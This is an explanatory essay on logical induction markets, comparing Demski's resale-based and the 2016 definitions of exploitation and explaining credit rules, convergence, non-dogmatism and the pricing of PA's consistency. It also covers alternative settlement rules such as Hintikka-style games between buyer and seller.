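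### The same share in plausible worlds

On day 3 of the first example, with C at 58 cents, the trader's single share would resell for 2 cents less than it cost. On the 2016 account, the trader is 40 cents ahead in the plausible worlds where C is true and 60 cents behind where C is false. When it sells the share at 70 cents on day 4, the purchase and the sale cancel, and it is 10 cents ahead in every world. Resale profits therefore count on the 2016 account too, because a sale is another trade.

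For a single sentence, the difference between the accounts comes down to one term:

worth in world W = resale gain + Hₙ · (W(C) − Pₙ).

The term is zero when the trader holds no shares. Otherwise, if the price is strictly between 0 and 1, the term is positive in some worlds and negative in others.

There is also a direct link between the two valuations. If one weights the worlds where C is true by the current price and the rest by one minus the price, the average worth on day 3 is

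0.58 × 40 − 0.42 × 60 = −2 cents,

which is the resale result. At 70 cents, just before the sale, the average is 0.70 × 40 − 0.30 × 60 = 10 cents. The same holds for holdings in many sentences, provided that the prices are coherent, meaning that they match some probability distribution over the plausible worlds. The resale gain is then the market's own average of what the trader might be worth, whereas the 2016 definition of exploitation looks at the highest and lowest values.

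At coherent prices, the resale value of a trader's holdings is an average of their values in plausible worlds, so it cannot exceed the highest of those values. A trader with unlimited resale gains therefore has unlimited gains in plausible worlds, and if its losses in those worlds are bounded, it also exploits the market in the 2016 sense. The reverse does not follow, because the average can stay low while the gains in a few unlikely worlds grow very large.

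The accounts also treat provable sentences a little differently. In the 2016 paper's informal "1 + 1 = 2" example, the reasoner collects 50 cents a day from the buyer, and after the proof it pays out $1 a day. The commenter asked why the buyer does not also receive a dollar for each share bought before the proof, and Demski was unsure about the passage too. The formal definition does count those earlier shares.

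In Demski's version, the reasoner takes 50 cents from the trader each day and returns it the next morning, until the morning after the proof, when it must return $1. From then on, the trader pays $1 a day and gets $1 back. A trader who holds one share at a time makes 50 cents in total, and one who had accumulated 99 shares makes $49.50. Neither can make more from this sentence, because the market can no longer misprice it. A trader can gain without limit only if the market misprices one sentence after another.

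### Credit against logical guarantees

Being able to resell shares does not by itself make the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1. In the earlier market, C always costs 55 cents and its negation 40. A trader with $1 who buys one share of each can only resell the pair for the 95 cents it paid, and it cannot buy another pair with the remaining 5 cents.

The commenter raised a similar puzzle about provable sentences. If a share of A pays only when A is proved, and a share of "not A" pays only when "not A" is proved, a proof of A triggers no payment on "not A". Why can't the market keep pricing "not A" at 70 cents?

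In his answer, Demski describes the algorithm's allowances as credit. The market maker lets a trader spend the least it is worth in any plausible world, even before that money has been paid. In his example, a trader holds a bet that pays $10 if A is true and another that pays $2 if B is true. As long as A and B might both be false, these bets add nothing to what the trader can spend. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", the bets pay $12 if both sentences are true, $10 if only A is, and $2 if only B is. The market maker therefore treats the trader as having $2, even if nobody ever proves either sentence. Demski compares this to a bookmaker who lets a gambler bet without putting down money because the gambler's existing bets are sure to cover it.

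The rule resolves the puzzle about "not A" because, once A is proved, "not A" is false in every plausible world. A trader who sells a share of "not A" for 70 cents owes nothing in any of these worlds, so all 70 cents count as money to spend. The trader can keep selling until the price falls to almost nothing.

The table shows three positions of a trader who starts with $1, when C costs 55 cents and its negation 40 cents.

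| Position | Cash left | Cash plus resale value | Least worth in any plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shares | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| One share of C | $0.45 | $1.00 | $0.45 |
| One share of C and one of its negation | $0.05 | $1.00 | $1.05 |

Under the credit rule, a single undecided share counts for less than its resale value, because it might be worthless, but the pair counts for more. The trader can spend $1.05 after buying one pair and $1.10 after buying two. Each purchase raises its credit, so it can buy any number of pairs.

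By contrast, a trader who sells these pairs receives 95 cents for each and owes $1 in every plausible world, so its credit falls by 5 cents a pair. If it started with $1, it has to stop after 20 pairs. Buyers can therefore keep trading after any seller has run out of credit.

The market maker must then find prices at which the remaining orders gain almost nothing. An order for q pairs gains q × (1 − price of C − price of its negation) in every plausible world. If the order is for 1,000 pairs and the market maker can allow a gain of at most 1 cent, the sum of the two prices can be at most a thousandth of a cent below $1. If the sum is more than $1, traders sell pairs instead and push it down, so the two prices come to add up to $1 without a proof of either sentence.

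Credit makes prices respect other logical relations in the same way. Suppose PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, and the prices are 20 cents for φ, 30 cents for ψ and 60 cents for "φ or ψ". A trader sells one share of "φ or ψ" and buys one each of φ and ψ. It keeps 10 cents, because the payouts on these shares cancel in every plausible world. Garrabrant and colleagues use this trade to show that the limiting prices obey the addition rule of probability, even for sentences that PA leaves undecided.

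The check behind the rule takes a lot of computing. Suppose a trader owns one share in each of 50 sentences. Its worst plausible world is the one that makes the fewest of them true, which is also the one that makes the most of their negations true. Finding an assignment of truth values that satisfies as many formulas as possible is called maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026) proves that, in a market with fixed odds, a set of trades guarantees a profit exactly when a matching inequality holds for every probability function. Whether the trades guarantee a profit and whether the inequality always holds both correspond to a bounded version of MaxSAT. For the pair, the inequality is that the probabilities of C and its negation add up to at least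 1.

### Two definitions of exploitation

Demski prefers to define exploitation by a trader's actual wealth, in the version of the market where the trader sells everything each morning. A trader exploits the market if its wealth has no upper limit over time, even if that wealth falls between peaks. The 2016 definition also requires gains with no upper limit, but measures them across all the worlds that were plausible at the time. The table applies both tests to four traders, counting only money from resale as wealth in Demski's sense.

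| Prices | Trader | Resale gain | Worth in plausible worlds | Exploits by resale? | Exploits in the 2016 sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C swings between 60 and 70 cents for ever | Buys one share at 60, sells it at 70 | 10 cents per swing | Rises without limit in all of them | Yes | Yes |
| C always 55 cents, its negation always 40 | Buys a pair every day | None | Rises by 5 cents a day in all of them | No | Yes |
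| C always 55 cents | Buys a share every day | None | No ceiling and no floor | No | No |
| Independent sentences at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … of a dollar | Buys one share of each | None | Floor of −$1, no ceiling | No | Yes |

The resale test allows prices of 55 and 40 cents for the pair, but those prices could not last in a market that applied the credit rule, because the rule lets the trader borrow 5 cents more every day. The rule does not help the last trader in the table, because that trader's gains depend on which sentences are true.

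This last case needs an infinite sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that are independent, meaning that PA allows every combination of truth values for them. Logicians can construct such sequences from sentences that refer to their own provability. A more obvious sequence starts with the consistency of PA, followed by the consistency of PA plus that first sentence as an axiom, and so on. These sentences are not independent, because a theory can't be consistent if part of it is inconsistent, so each sentence implies the ones before it.

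Suppose the market always prices φₙ at 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so φ₁ is 50 cents, φ₂ is 25 cents and so on, and a trader buys one share of φₙ on day n. After n days the trader has spent 1 − 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so it can never lose a whole dollar. In the world where all the sentences are true, its shares are worth n dollars and it is more than n − 1 dollars ahead. PA never rules out this world, so the trader exploits the market in the 2016 sense. But because the prices never change, the trader gets back exactly what it paid whenever it sells its shares.

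According to the market's prices, this trader has almost no chance of large gains. The probability that at least one sentence after the tenth is true is at most 1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + … = 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. After the twentieth, it is about one in a million. The probability that infinitely many of the sentences are true is therefore zero, and the trader's gains are unlimited only in worlds where that happens. Its average worth is zero on every day, which matches its resale gain.

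*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post on an online research forum, extends the idea to every fixed list of coherent prices. Independent sentences can stand for the digits of an endless string of 0s and 1s. Exactly one of the 2ᵐ possibilities for the first m digits is true, so their prices add up to $1 and at least one costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars. The trader in the post works through all these possibilities in turn, each day selling everything it owns and spending $1 on the next. When it reaches the cheapest one of length m, it gets at least 2ᵐ shares for its $1. It can never lose more than $1, because prices are fixed and it always sells its shares for what it paid. But in a world that always follows the cheaper digit, the value of its holdings reaches ever higher peaks.

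The result applies even to the prices that a logical inductor approaches in the limit. If a market used those prices from the first day, a trader would exploit it in the 2016 sense but would never make any money by reselling shares.

The post concludes that the 2016 criterion may be too strict and suggests two ways to relax it. One is to count unlimited gains only if the worlds in which they occur have positive total probability. This would allow the prices 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The other is to require the trader's worth to climb towards infinity, so that occasional peaks are not enough. This would not allow those prices, because the trader's worth rises every day in the world where all the sentences are true. A reply to the post sketches a trader that would defeat any constant prices under this second standard too.

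Demski agrees that the 2016 definition is stricter than his own, but he does not find the extra behaviour it forbids especially irrational. He sees reason to care about actually losing unlimited money, but isn't convinced there is the same reason to care about losing it in a hypothetical world.

However, mathematicians sometimes adopt an undecidable sentence as a new axiom, and a reasoner should be ready for this. Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on an additional sentence gives a logical inductor for the enlarged set of theorems. A reasoner that priced φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would do badly if all of these sentences became axioms. Its hypothetical losses would become real, because it would owe a dollar on every share it had sold.

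Demski also says that he has an unpublished proof that the two definitions are equivalent for the 2016 algorithm and for a larger class of "reasonable" logical inductors. He calls the result non-trivial and gives the intuition behind it, but the thread does not contain the proof, so readers cannot check the result. The cases above, in which the definitions differ, do not refute his claim because it covers only certain logical inductors.

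The intuition is that a reasoner who does not know the future can be sure of avoiding unlimited losses in reality only by avoiding them in every plausible world. Suppose a pricing rule depends only on what the deductive process has listed so far, and keeps the prices at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on as long as none of the φ sentences appears. If the process lists only PA's theorems, the rule loses nothing. But another process could list the same theorems for a long time and then add the first thousand φ sentences, and the rule would lose more than $999 to a trader who had bought them. A similar process exists for any other number of sentences. Once the first batch appeared, however, the rule could raise its remaining prices, so its loss on each of these processes might still be limited. To prove the intuition right, a further argument has to produce a single process on which the losses grow without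 limit.

### Objections to lending against logic

The commenter accepted that credit lets traders correct inconsistent prices, but called the arrangement "very questionable". One complaint was that the market maker has to interpret the deductive process's output. To give credit against "A or B", for example, it has to use the meaning of "or". In a plain betting market, it would only need to compare strings of symbols and pay out a share when the share's sentence matches a listed one.

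Little interpretation is needed, since truth tables are enough to find the plausible worlds. But the objection correctly identifies an assumption in the rule for valuing holdings, that exactly one of C and its negation is true. The prices of the two add up to $1 because of this assumption, and nothing that the deductive process proves about C requires the market maker to use it.

A more serious complaint is that an inconsistent theory would bankrupt the market maker. Suppose a trader has bought 1,000 shares of C and 1,000 of its negation for $1,000 in total, and the deductive process then lists both sentences. The market maker must pay for both instead of one, so it owes $2,000. It also cannot set further credit limits, because no world makes both sentences true, which leaves no plausible world in which to value anyone's holdings.

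Any market meets the 2016 definition in this case, whatever its prices. If no worlds are plausible from some day on, there are no further values to consider, so every trader's gains are bounded and no trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore assume that the theory is consistent when they prove what logical inductors can do. A market maker that lends against PA's theorems relies on PA's consistency, which PA itself cannot prove.

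The commenter also imagined a sentence that is undecidable, whose undecidability is itself undecidable, and so on without end, but was not sure what would go wrong. This does not seem to threaten the credit rule, which depends only on the combinations of truth values that the listed theorems still allow, not on whether a sentence is known to be undecidable. However, the market maker would be unable to find out whether a loan secured on such a sentence will ever be repaid.

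Demski's reply in the thread discussed the definition of exploitation and did not address these complaints. He had already granted the main point behind them, that logical bets may never pay out, so a realistic lender should not assume that its borrowers can cover their debts. He argued that an ideal prediction market, unlike a betting business, exists to produce consistent prices, and that it should let traders profit from inconsistent ones even when no money will ever settle the bets.

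## Where the prices of undecidable sentences settle

If a share of C, the sentence that PA is consistent, pays only what it sells for on a later day, then its price today depends on a later price, which depends on a still later one, and so on without end, because no proof ever settles C. Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless prove that a logical inductor's price for C converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, and that this limit is coherent with the limiting prices of all other sentences. These results constrain the limit but do not determine it.

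### Prices stop swinging

If the price of a sentence φ never settled, it would fall below one level, say 50 cents, and rise above a higher one, say 70 cents, infinitely often. The trader mentioned earlier, who buys low and sells high, would profit from each swing.

The trader's rule has to be continuous, and it also has to limit the trader's risk. A trader that simply buys whenever the price is low might collect 10 shares before the next rise, then 100, then 1,000. It would profit from every batch, but its possible losses while holding a batch would grow without limit, so it would not exploit the market in the 2016 sense. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share. It starts buying when the price drops below 55 cents and has a full share by 50 cents. It starts selling above 65 cents and has sold everything by 70 cents. Its cash on any day is at least

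0.05 × (shares bought and sold so far) − 0.60 × (shares held now).

The second term never exceeds 60 cents, but if the price keeps swinging, the first grows without limit. The trader would then exploit the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor. So the price of every sentence φ approaches a limit, written P∞(φ).

This trader earns its profit in cash, by reselling, so the argument also works under Demski's definition, which counts only actual wealth. The argument assumes nothing about φ except that a share is never worth less than zero, so it doesn't help locate the limit. A price for C that stayed at 5 cents or at 95 cents forever would pass this test.

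### One distribution over all the ways to complete the theory

A complete extension of PA contains all of PA's theorems and, for each sentence φ, either φ or ¬φ. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting prices form a probability distribution over the complete consistent extensions, in which P∞(φ) is the total probability of the extensions that contain φ. Haim Gaifman's 1964 theorem means they only need to check three conditions on the limiting prices: every theorem has price $1, every refutable sentence has price $0, and if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their two prices.

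Suppose the price of a theorem settled at 97 cents. A trader could wait until the deductive process had established the theorem and the price was close to its limit, then buy one share a day and gain about 3 cents on each. A trader that sells refutable sentences enforces the second condition in the same way, and the trader described earlier, which trades "φ or ψ" against separate shares of φ and ψ, enforces the third. None of these traders has to work out when to start. Because the prices converge, a suitable day exists, and some program on the list of traders has that day written into it.

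Let C₂ be the sentence that PA remains consistent when C is added as an axiom. C₂ implies C, so C₂ cannot end at a higher price than C. If C ends at 80 cents and C₂ at 70, the distribution gives 70 per cent to extensions that contain both, 10 per cent to those that contain C without C₂, and 20 per cent to those that contain ¬C. The final price of C is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if an extension drawn at random from this distribution contains C, although no one ever makes the draw.

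Coherence alone still allows extreme prices. A coherent distribution could give all its probability to extensions that contain ¬C, which would set the price of C to zero. Logical inductors are also not the only algorithms that achieve coherence in the limit. An algorithm that Demski published in 2012 does too.

### Why the price stays off zero and one

Garrabrant and colleagues call their next result non-dogmatism. If PA does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is above 0, and if PA does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) is below 1.

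The trader that keeps the price of φ from going to zero starts with $1. It buys one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would eventually make all these purchases without spending more than its dollar. The value of its shares would grow without bound in plausible worlds where φ is true, and PA never rules those worlds out. A second trader keeps the price below $1 by selling one share at 50 cents, one at 75 cents, one at 87.5 cents and so on. It risks at most $1 in total, and gains nearly $1 on each later sale in worlds where φ is false.

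Unlike convergence, this result depends on how one values shares that nobody redeems. Suppose the price of C halves every day. By the time the first trader buys its tenth share, for about a tenth of a cent, it has spent almost a dollar on shares with a total resale value of about one cent. A market that priced C at zero every day would also lose no money to traders who resell their shares. The price of C therefore stays away from zero because the 2016 definition counts gains in worlds that no proof has excluded. If Demski's unpublished claim that the two definitions agree for "reasonable" logical inductors is correct, the result also holds for resale, but only in those markets.

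Many theories have infinitely many axioms, and a positive price for each axiom is not enough to keep the price of the whole theory above zero. If the market treated the axioms as independent and priced each at 50 cents, the first ten together would cost about a tenth of a cent, and the price would approach zero as more were added. Uniform non-dogmatism prevents this. If a program can generate a list of sentences that are jointly consistent with the theory behind the market, then there is a single number ε above zero such that every sentence on the list has a final price of at least ε. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in a market that starts from pure logic. They let the nth sentence on the list join the first n axioms with "and". Every such sentence has a final price of at least ε, so the final distribution gives the whole of ZFC a positive probability,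 provided ZFC is consistent.

A bargain-hunting trader enforces this floor too. As the list grows, the trader buys one share when a sentence on it falls to 50 cents, another when one falls to 25 cents, and so on. Without a common floor, it would complete all these purchases for at most $1, and every share would be worth $1 in worlds where the entire list is true, so its possible payout would be unlimited. The independent sentences of the previous section can all be true together, so their prices cannot settle at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

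### A floor that depends on simplicity

The floor for a single sentence depends on how simple the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, where no program may be the beginning of another. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant c above zero with

P∞(φ) ≥ c · 2^−κ(φ) if PA does not refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − c · 2^−κ(φ) if PA does not prove φ.

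The floor on a sentence's price halves with each extra bit in the program that outputs the sentence, so a sentence with a billion symbols in a regular pattern can have a higher floor than a short but irregular one.

The restriction on programs ensures that the numbers 2^−κ(φ) add up to at most 1 over all sentences. A trader can therefore divide one dollar among them, setting aside 2^−κ(φ) dollars for φ and spending it in instalments as the price falls. It cannot compute κ exactly, but it can improve its estimates by running more programs. If there were no constant c, some unrefuted sentences would settle at less than a thousandth of 2^−κ(φ), others at less than a millionth, and so on. The trader could then buy ever larger numbers of shares with its small reserves, and its possible gains would be unbounded.

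The theorem gives no value for c, and we can infer little about C in particular from the bound. A program that prints C needs only a few more bits to print ¬C, so the two sentences have nearly the same lower bound on their prices.

Sentences that belong to a simple pattern can end well above their individual floors. Suppose the language also contains new statements b₁, b₂, b₃, …, which no axiom mentions. A reasoner who treated them as fair coin tosses would give a probability of 2^−1000 to the first thousand all being true. The limiting prices give this at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives to a run of a thousand 1s. For such a regular sequence, that probability stays above some positive level however long the run. The same guarantee covers every other finite pattern of true and false, so the limiting prices favour patterns that a short program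 can generate, even for statements on which the axioms have no bearing.

### Consistency in general and up to a given length

Let Con(n) be the claim that no proof of a contradiction from PA has n or fewer symbols. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these claims, because only finitely many strings have n or fewer symbols and PA can verify that none of them is such a proof. Coherence then requires the price of every Con(n) to settle at $1.

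For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of Con(f(n)) on day n also approaches $1 as n increases, even if the deductive process takes far longer to confirm the claim. If f(n) is 10 to the power 10ⁿ, the claim for day 3 concerns proofs of up to 10^1000 symbols, but the sentence is short because it contains the formula for f(n) instead of the written-out number. A trader can enforce the high price by buying one share whenever the day's claim costs less than 95 cents, then waiting for the deductive process to confirm it and collecting the dollar before looking for the next claim below that price. The wait may be immense, but it is finite, and the trader never risks more than $1.

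Logical inductors do more than pass this test, which a market could pass by pricing every theory's consistency at $1 until someone found a contradiction. Given a list of inconsistent theories that a program can write out quickly, the price on day n of "theory n is consistent" approaches zero as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to have been found by then.

C is the claim that Con(n) holds for every n. By non-dogmatism, its price settles below $1, however many of the finite versions Con(n) are confirmed. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this final price need not even be high.

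This looks odd but is coherent. If C ends at 80 cents, the remaining 20 per cent of the probability belongs to extensions that contain ¬C together with Con(1), Con(2), Con(3) and so on. Each of these extensions implies that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction, but that this number is not 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number. Such numbers are called non-standard. They are larger than every ordinary number, and PA's axioms do not exclude them. If PA is consistent, the trader who sells C to keep it below $1 gains only in worlds that contain a non-standard proof of a contradiction. C is then true of the ordinary natural numbers, but its price never reaches $1, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to define truth as the final price.

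### What logic leaves open

The criterion does not determine whether the price of C settles at 5 cents or at 95. One can change the weights in a logical inductor over PA to get another logical inductor with a different final price for C.

Suppose the price of C settles at 50 cents in a market with prices P. A second market gives nine times as much weight to the worlds where C is true. Its price for a sentence φ is

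q = [9 · P(φ and C) + P(φ and ¬C)] / [9 · P(C) + P(¬C)].

For C itself, this settles at 4.5/5, or 90 cents.

The second market is also a logical inductor, because any trader who exploited it would have a counterpart who exploited the first. Whenever the trader buys one share of φ for q dollars in the second market, the counterpart buys nine shares of "φ and C" and one of "φ and ¬C" in the first, and sells 9q shares of C and q shares of ¬C. By the formula for q, the sales bring in as much as the purchases cost. The counterpart's position is worth nine times the original trader's if C is true, and the same if C is false. A full proof needs some extra rules for early days, when incoherent prices can push q above $1, but these rules do not affect where the prices settle.

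With other weights in place of 9, C can end at any price strictly between 0 and 1. Both markets assign $1 to the same theorems and satisfy every result above, with different values of the constant c.

In the 2016 algorithm, these weights come from the starting money and the order of the traders. Moving a trader from tenth to twentieth place cuts its orders to about a thousandth of their size. The order in which the algorithm tries candidate prices also matters, because it accepts the first list of prices that passes its test. If a sentence is provable, these choices affect only how soon its price rises, since a proof eventually makes its buyers richer and its sellers poorer in every plausible world. No proof does this for C, so these choices can affect its price forever.

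### Why the final prices would fail as starting prices

No program could use the limiting prices from the first day, even though they are coherent and avoid extremes on undecidable sentences. A program that computed them even to within a third of a dollar would separate PA's theorems from its refutable sentences, which is impossible. Even if someone supplied the prices, the trader described earlier would exploit them in the 2016 sense by staking its money on one long string of independent sentences after another.

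This trader cannot exploit a market that approaches the same prices, because those prices settle at different speeds. On any given day, some long strings have prices that are still far from their limits. Suppose the trader's possible gains never exceed $1,000 and it still has 50 cents to spend. Any string it buys, however long, must then cost at least about a twentieth of a cent, because at a lower price the 50 cents would buy too many shares. But there are more than a million strings of length 20, and their final prices add up to $1, so only about 2,000 of them can end at a twentieth of a cent or more. Nearly all the others must fall in price at some point after the trader buys them. If the price falls before the trader sells, the trader loses part of its money and has less to spend on the next string. At fixed prices, the trader can search through all the strings without losing money.

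### Bubbles without a final day

A standard argument against bubbles works backwards from a final day. If a share will pay its true value on day 100, nobody will pay more on day 99 than they expect that value to be. Nobody on day 98 can then hope to sell it for more than that on day 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Each Con(n) has such a final day, but C does not, so a high price for C could rest entirely on traders expecting a high price later.

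Convergence answers part of this objection. The price of C cannot rise forever, because it never exceeds $1, and it cannot swing widely forever, because a trader would profit from the swings. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, along any list of sentences that a program can generate quickly, the gap between the day's price and the market's expectation of a given later price shrinks toward zero. Over time, today's price therefore comes to include a rise that the market already expects.

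A bubble that never bursts passes all these tests. If C stays at 90 cents, or at 10, its expected later price equals its current price. Coherence only requires the prices of related sentences to be consistent with C's, so if C costs 90 cents, ¬C must cost 10 cents and C₂ at most 90. The reweighted market shows that the starting weights alone can produce a final price of 90 cents.

Temporary bubbles can also last a very long time. The trader from the convergence proof needs an allowance of $1 and makes at least 10 cents each time the price goes from below 50 cents to above 70 and back. If it were tenth on the list, the 2016 algorithm would cap its worth at $6,144, which would allow about 61,000 such swings before the price had to settle. If it were hundredth, the cap would allow more than 10³¹ swings.

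## Other rules for settling bets that no proof decides

Neither account ties the price of a share in C to whether PA is actually consistent. Two other proposals change what a share entitles its owner to. In one, the buyer and seller play a game that ends in a calculation. In the other, the market has no built-in logic, and traders earn money only by anticipating price changes.

### Claims that no observation settles

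Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, classify claims by what a finite amount of observation can show. "Bob will die" is verifiable, because if it is true, someone will eventually observe it. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, because his death would refute it. A market can handle both claims. A share in "Bob will die" pays $1 when Bob dies, while a share in "Bob is immortal" pays $1 immediately, which the owner must return if he dies. C is also falsifiable, since a single proof of a contradiction would refute it.

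"There are infinitely many primes" means that for every number there is a larger prime. Checking finitely many numbers can neither confirm nor refute this, because a list of primes doesn't show that more will always follow, and a long gap doesn't show that there are no more. The 2016 market settles the bet because PA proves the claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that this takes PA's authority for granted. They would like to use a market to explain why anyone should trust a formal theory, ideally because traders who rely on it make money.

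One alternative is to settle the claim provisionally each day, considering only numbers up to t on day t. For example, the false claim that there are only finitely many primes means that some number x has no prime above it. On day t, this claim counts as true if some x up to t has no prime between it and t. The number t always qualifies, because numbers above t aren't considered. So a share in the false claim is worth $1 every day, and a share in the true claim that there are infinitely many primes is worth nothing.

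Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate the problem with an infinite board whose column x is black up to row x and white beyond it. No column is entirely black, but any square section at the board's corner contains a column that is black throughout that section.

They also prove that no cleverer rule works for every sentence of arithmetic. Let v(t, P) be the value of a share in P on day t, as computed by some program. The value should approach 1 if P is true and 0 if P is false. The statement that it approaches 1 has the form

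for every margin, there is a day such that, for every later day, v(t, P) is within the margin of 1.

This has three alternating quantifiers ("for every", "there is", "for every"). If the rule worked for all sentences, a single formula of this form would define arithmetical truth. No formula of arithmetic can do that, by Tarski's theorem, and a refinement of the theorem shows that a formula with three alternating quantifiers cannot define truth even for just the sentences with four. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore state their result for any market that includes all sentences with four such quantifiers. The result also covers scoring rules, which reward a forecaster according to the probability she stated.

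The theorem as stated does not cover the claim about primes, which has only two quantifiers, but a small change to the argument does. If v(t, P) always approaches 0 or 1, then P is true exactly when there is a day after which v(t, P) stays above one half. That condition has the form "there is ... for every ...". By the same refinement of Tarski's theorem, no formula of this form can pick out all the true sentences of the form "for every ... there is ...". A rule could settle the primes claim alone by always paying $1, but no single rule can settle all claims of its form.

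### A game between buyer and seller

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead use a game devised by the logician Jaakko Hintikka, in which the buyer of a share tries to verify the sentence and the seller tries to falsify it. The buyer chooses a number wherever the sentence contains "there is a number", and the seller chooses one wherever it contains "for every number". Once they have made all the choices, a calculation settles the remaining statement about those particular numbers, and the winner collects $1.

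In the game for the infinity of primes, suppose the seller chooses 13. The buyer can multiply the primes up to 13 and add 1, which gives 30,031. Dividing this by any prime up to 13 leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors are all larger than 13. The buyer wins by naming either of them, 59 or 509. Euclid's method works this way for any number the seller chooses.

Hintikka's players name one number at a time, but these traders may name any finite set of numbers. A buyer who can show that either 5 or 12 has the required property, without knowing which, can name both.

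Each trader is a program that places orders and chooses moves. The market might match a trader who buys P at 70 cents with one who buys its negation at 30 cents. Their stakes make up the $1 prize, so the two prices must add up to $1. Traders can spend only the money they have, whereas the 2016 algorithm gives them credit. Each order concerns a single sentence and never grows as that sentence's price rises, so a balancing price is easy to find without a fixed-point theorem.

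A sentence is constructively true if some program can play the buyer's side and beat every program on the other side. The main theorem is that the price of a constructively true sentence approaches $1. Suppose the price kept falling below 95 cents. A trader with the winning program could buy a share each time, win the game and gain at least 5 cents, so its cash would grow without limit. But the market as a whole holds equal amounts of each sentence and its negation, so it wins exactly as many games as it loses, and no trader can take unlimited money out of it. The same argument with the sides exchanged shows that the price of a constructively false sentence approaches zero.

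Traders have limited computing time each day, so the rules let a player pass while it works out a move. If PA is consistent, a trader who has sold a share of C loses as soon as it names any number, because no number encodes a contradiction, so it does better to pass forever. The buyer then never collects the dollar and can recover money only by reselling the share. The published proof has a gap because it does not deal with such a seller.

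A deadline would force the seller to move, but it would also defeat honest players who need a very long search. Paying the buyer $1 at the start, as in the bet on Bob's immortality, would remove the seller's reason to stall. The buyer would then have to keep that dollar in reserve in case they had to return it.

### What the games would decide

If someone closes this gap, the market gives C a final price of $1, provided PA is consistent. In the 2016 market, the price of C always settles below $1.

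The same holds for every true claim with the form of the one about primes, since a buyer can search until it finds an answer to the seller's number. If such a claim is false, some number has no answer, and a seller wins by naming it. Perhaps nobody knows which number that is, but the list of all programs includes one that names it. Final prices would therefore match the truth for all claims with at most two alternating quantifiers, including those that PA leaves undecided.

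With three quantifiers, a sentence can be neither constructively true nor constructively false. One example is "for every program there is a number of steps such that, if the program ever halts, it halts within that many steps". This sentence is true, because any number will do for a program that never halts. In the game, the seller names a program, the buyer names a number of steps, and the seller wins by showing that the program halts later than that. The sentence is not constructively true, because a buyer's program that could not lose could be used to determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. It is not constructively false either, because some buyer will name a large enough number for any program a seller starts with.

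For sentences like this one, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh claim only that the price converges. PA proves this sentence in a few lines, since each program either halts or does not, so its price in the 2016 market approaches $1. Settling bets by games can therefore remove the guarantee that an ordinary theorem's price approaches $1.

The final prices also do not form an ordinary probability distribution. In probability theory, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that some number up to n has it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that their prices cannot satisfy this rule for all sentences, because that would contradict their impossibility theorem. They also have no results about prices before the limit, so they have no counterpart to the 2016 results about learning patterns before the proofs are found.

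PA proves that "x has the property", for a particular x, implies "some number has the property", so coherence requires the second sentence's final price to be at least as high as the first's. One of their complaints about the 2016 market, that it establishes no relation between the two sentences, is therefore overstated. But the 2016 criterion allows C to end well below $1 even though every Con(n) ends at $1, and the games are meant to remove gaps of this kind.

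In a practical market, one side's moves might also take much more computation than the other's. A low price could then reflect the cost of finding a witness rather than doubt that one exists. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest separately selling the programs that play the game and adding their price back to the estimate.

### The assumption behind prices that sum to $1

The credit rule pushes the prices of C and its negation towards a total of $1. An earlier draft of the 2016 algorithm had the same effect through a direct exchange. If a sentence cost 50 cents and its negation 45 cents, a trader could buy a fifth of a share of each for 19 cents in total and sell them together to the market maker for 20 cents.

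Demski has since pointed out that both arrangements assume classical logic, so neither gives an independent reason to accept it. Buying both C and its negation yields a sure profit only if one of the two is guaranteed to pay. Someone who doubts that every sentence is either true or false has no reason to offer that guarantee.

Intuitionistic logic is classical logic without the law of excluded middle, the principle "A or not A" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intuitionistic Logic*). According to Demski, Sam Eisenstat has formulated a version of the 2016 market based on this logic. In this version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1, and some other probability rules also fail. Conditioning on excluded middle restores classical probabilities. Eisenstat has not published the work, so readers cannot check its proofs.

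### A market in goods

Demski then asks what logic a market would produce if nobody imposed one. His goods can be anything with a price between $0 and $1. No outside authority has to redeem them, so a trader gains or loses only when prices change from one day to the next. The quantity a trader orders may jump at a particular price, which the 2016 rules forbid, as long as the trader accepts any quantity in between at exactly that price.

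A trader can also go short, which means selling a share it does not own and owing that share until it buys one back. Demski's market maker has no plausible worlds to check, so it allows for the price rising to $1 by making the trader keep $1 for each share it owes.

In his example, Alice has 70 cents to invest in a good G and Bob has 30 cents to short it. At a price of p dollars, Alice can buy 0.70/p shares. Bob can put the money from his sales toward the required reserve, so he can short q shares if 0.30 + pq = q, which gives q = 0.30/(1 − p). At 50 cents, Alice would want 1.4 shares and Bob would sell only 0.6. The quantities match at 70 cents, where each trades one share.

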